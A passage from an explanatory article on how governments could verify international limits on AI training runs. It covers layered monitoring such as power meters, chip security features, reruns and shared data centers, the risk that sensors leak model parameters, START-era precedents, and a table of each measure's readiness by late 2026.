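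Each layer is meant to eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a violator would have to defeat all six. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, the six together would miss one in 64. But a state that kept its researchers isolated could weaken the last three layers at once, and a successful method of tampering with chips and sensors might weaken the first three. In the extreme case that each group of three always failed together, the six layers would miss one violation in four.

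That plan is still better than relying on one method. Its most useful feature is the mixture of people and machines, because tampering with a meter doesn't stop an employee from talking. The electronic layers could also provide details about a computation that most employees wouldn't know.

Harack and colleagues conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data center computations verifiable, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better methods will rapidly reduce the computation needed, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military work. To verify compliance, governments would install special-purpose devices in data centers and build a separate data center that both sides had checked. Computers there could examine an operator's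 records and report whether the operator had complied, without showing the records to the other country.

The verifier could copy the operator's code if it did the rerun on its own computers, and the operator could fake the result if it did the rerun itself. The shared data center, which neither side would control, could solve both problems, but each country would have to make sure the other hadn't hidden anything in the chips, the software or the building.

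### What a sensor would give away

Military and commercial developers can object that a sensor good enough to verify training might also reveal how they train their models or what users ask them. START's telemetry was less dangerous in this respect because a recording of a missile's acceleration only helps a rival understand the missile, while anyone who obtains a model's parameters has a copy of the model.

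The objection is more serious for some sensors than for others. A power meter that takes two readings a second, each stored in two bytes, produces 31 megabytes over a 90-day training run. The parameters of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, roughly 32,000 times as much, so the meter could not leak them all even if every byte revealed part of them. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, which measured a single chip, took 10 million readings a second. At two bytes per reading, it would collect a terabyte in 14 hours. Most of those readings wouldn't reveal any parameters, but the amount of data is too large to rule out a serious leak on volume alone.

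A network tap is riskier still because it intercepts the data that chips exchange. That data can include parameter updates during training and information derived from users' requests during inference.

Slow meters at the edge of the site therefore protect well against the theft of parameters, but less completely against other leaks. A competitor could still learn when a large run started, how long it lasted and how often it broke down, because those facts would fit in far less than 31 megabytes.

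Slow meters also make detection less accurate, because they miss the details that made training easy to recognize on single chips. There isn't much room to slow them further, since Kimpson and colleagues' detector missed most simulated runs once the meter averaged power over a full second.

A verifier could instead use a fast sensor inside a sealed device that analyzed the data on the spot and reported only whether something looked wrong. The operator would have to trust that the device wasn't sending out more than that, and the verifier would have to trust that nobody had altered it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends extensive vetting and strict limits on what such devices can transmit. It also warns that equipment that can stop a chip as well as monitor it could concentrate power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action.

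Arms control offers some precedents for limited disclosure. New START excluded data from the vehicles that carried the warheads. Under START, the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* forbade a country to publish the telemetry it had received, unless the parties agreed otherwise. That kept the data from the public and from third countries, but the rival still had it. An AI operator would need to keep its sensitive data from the rival as well.

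The same problem arises when one country wants to test another's unreleased model. Some Nvidia chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to let the verifier test a model without copying it, and to keep the test questions secret from the developer. They caution that existing chips might not withstand a state's attempts to break in. The verifier would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer actually used.

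### What was ready by late 2026

The main proposals date from 2024 and 2025. Research since then has mostly advanced the use of power sensors. The measures were at very different stages:

| Measure | Stage of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections to count chips | Possible immediately | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Established in other fields | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
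| Power meters | On sale; training detectors tested on single chips and in simulation | No test at a real data center, and no proven protection against tampering |
| Security features in chips | Some on sale | May not resist attack by a state |
| Reruns of declared work | Proposed, with some technical problems unsolved | A computer that both sides trust |
| Network taps that can verify work | In need of development | Checking the data without leaking it |
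| Jointly verified data center | Proposed | Agreement on the building and everything in it |

Governments could test some of these measures before agreeing to limit anything. START required each side to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing, about three years before the treaty came into force. Each side also had to supply sample data from one of its missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly recommends running pilot programs and having outside experts try to defeat the equipment.

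As of late 2026, no government was publicly known to have let a rival meter its AI data centers, inspect them or rerun their computations. The United States and China had no agreement limiting the size of training runs, so neither was obliged to declare its runs to the other.
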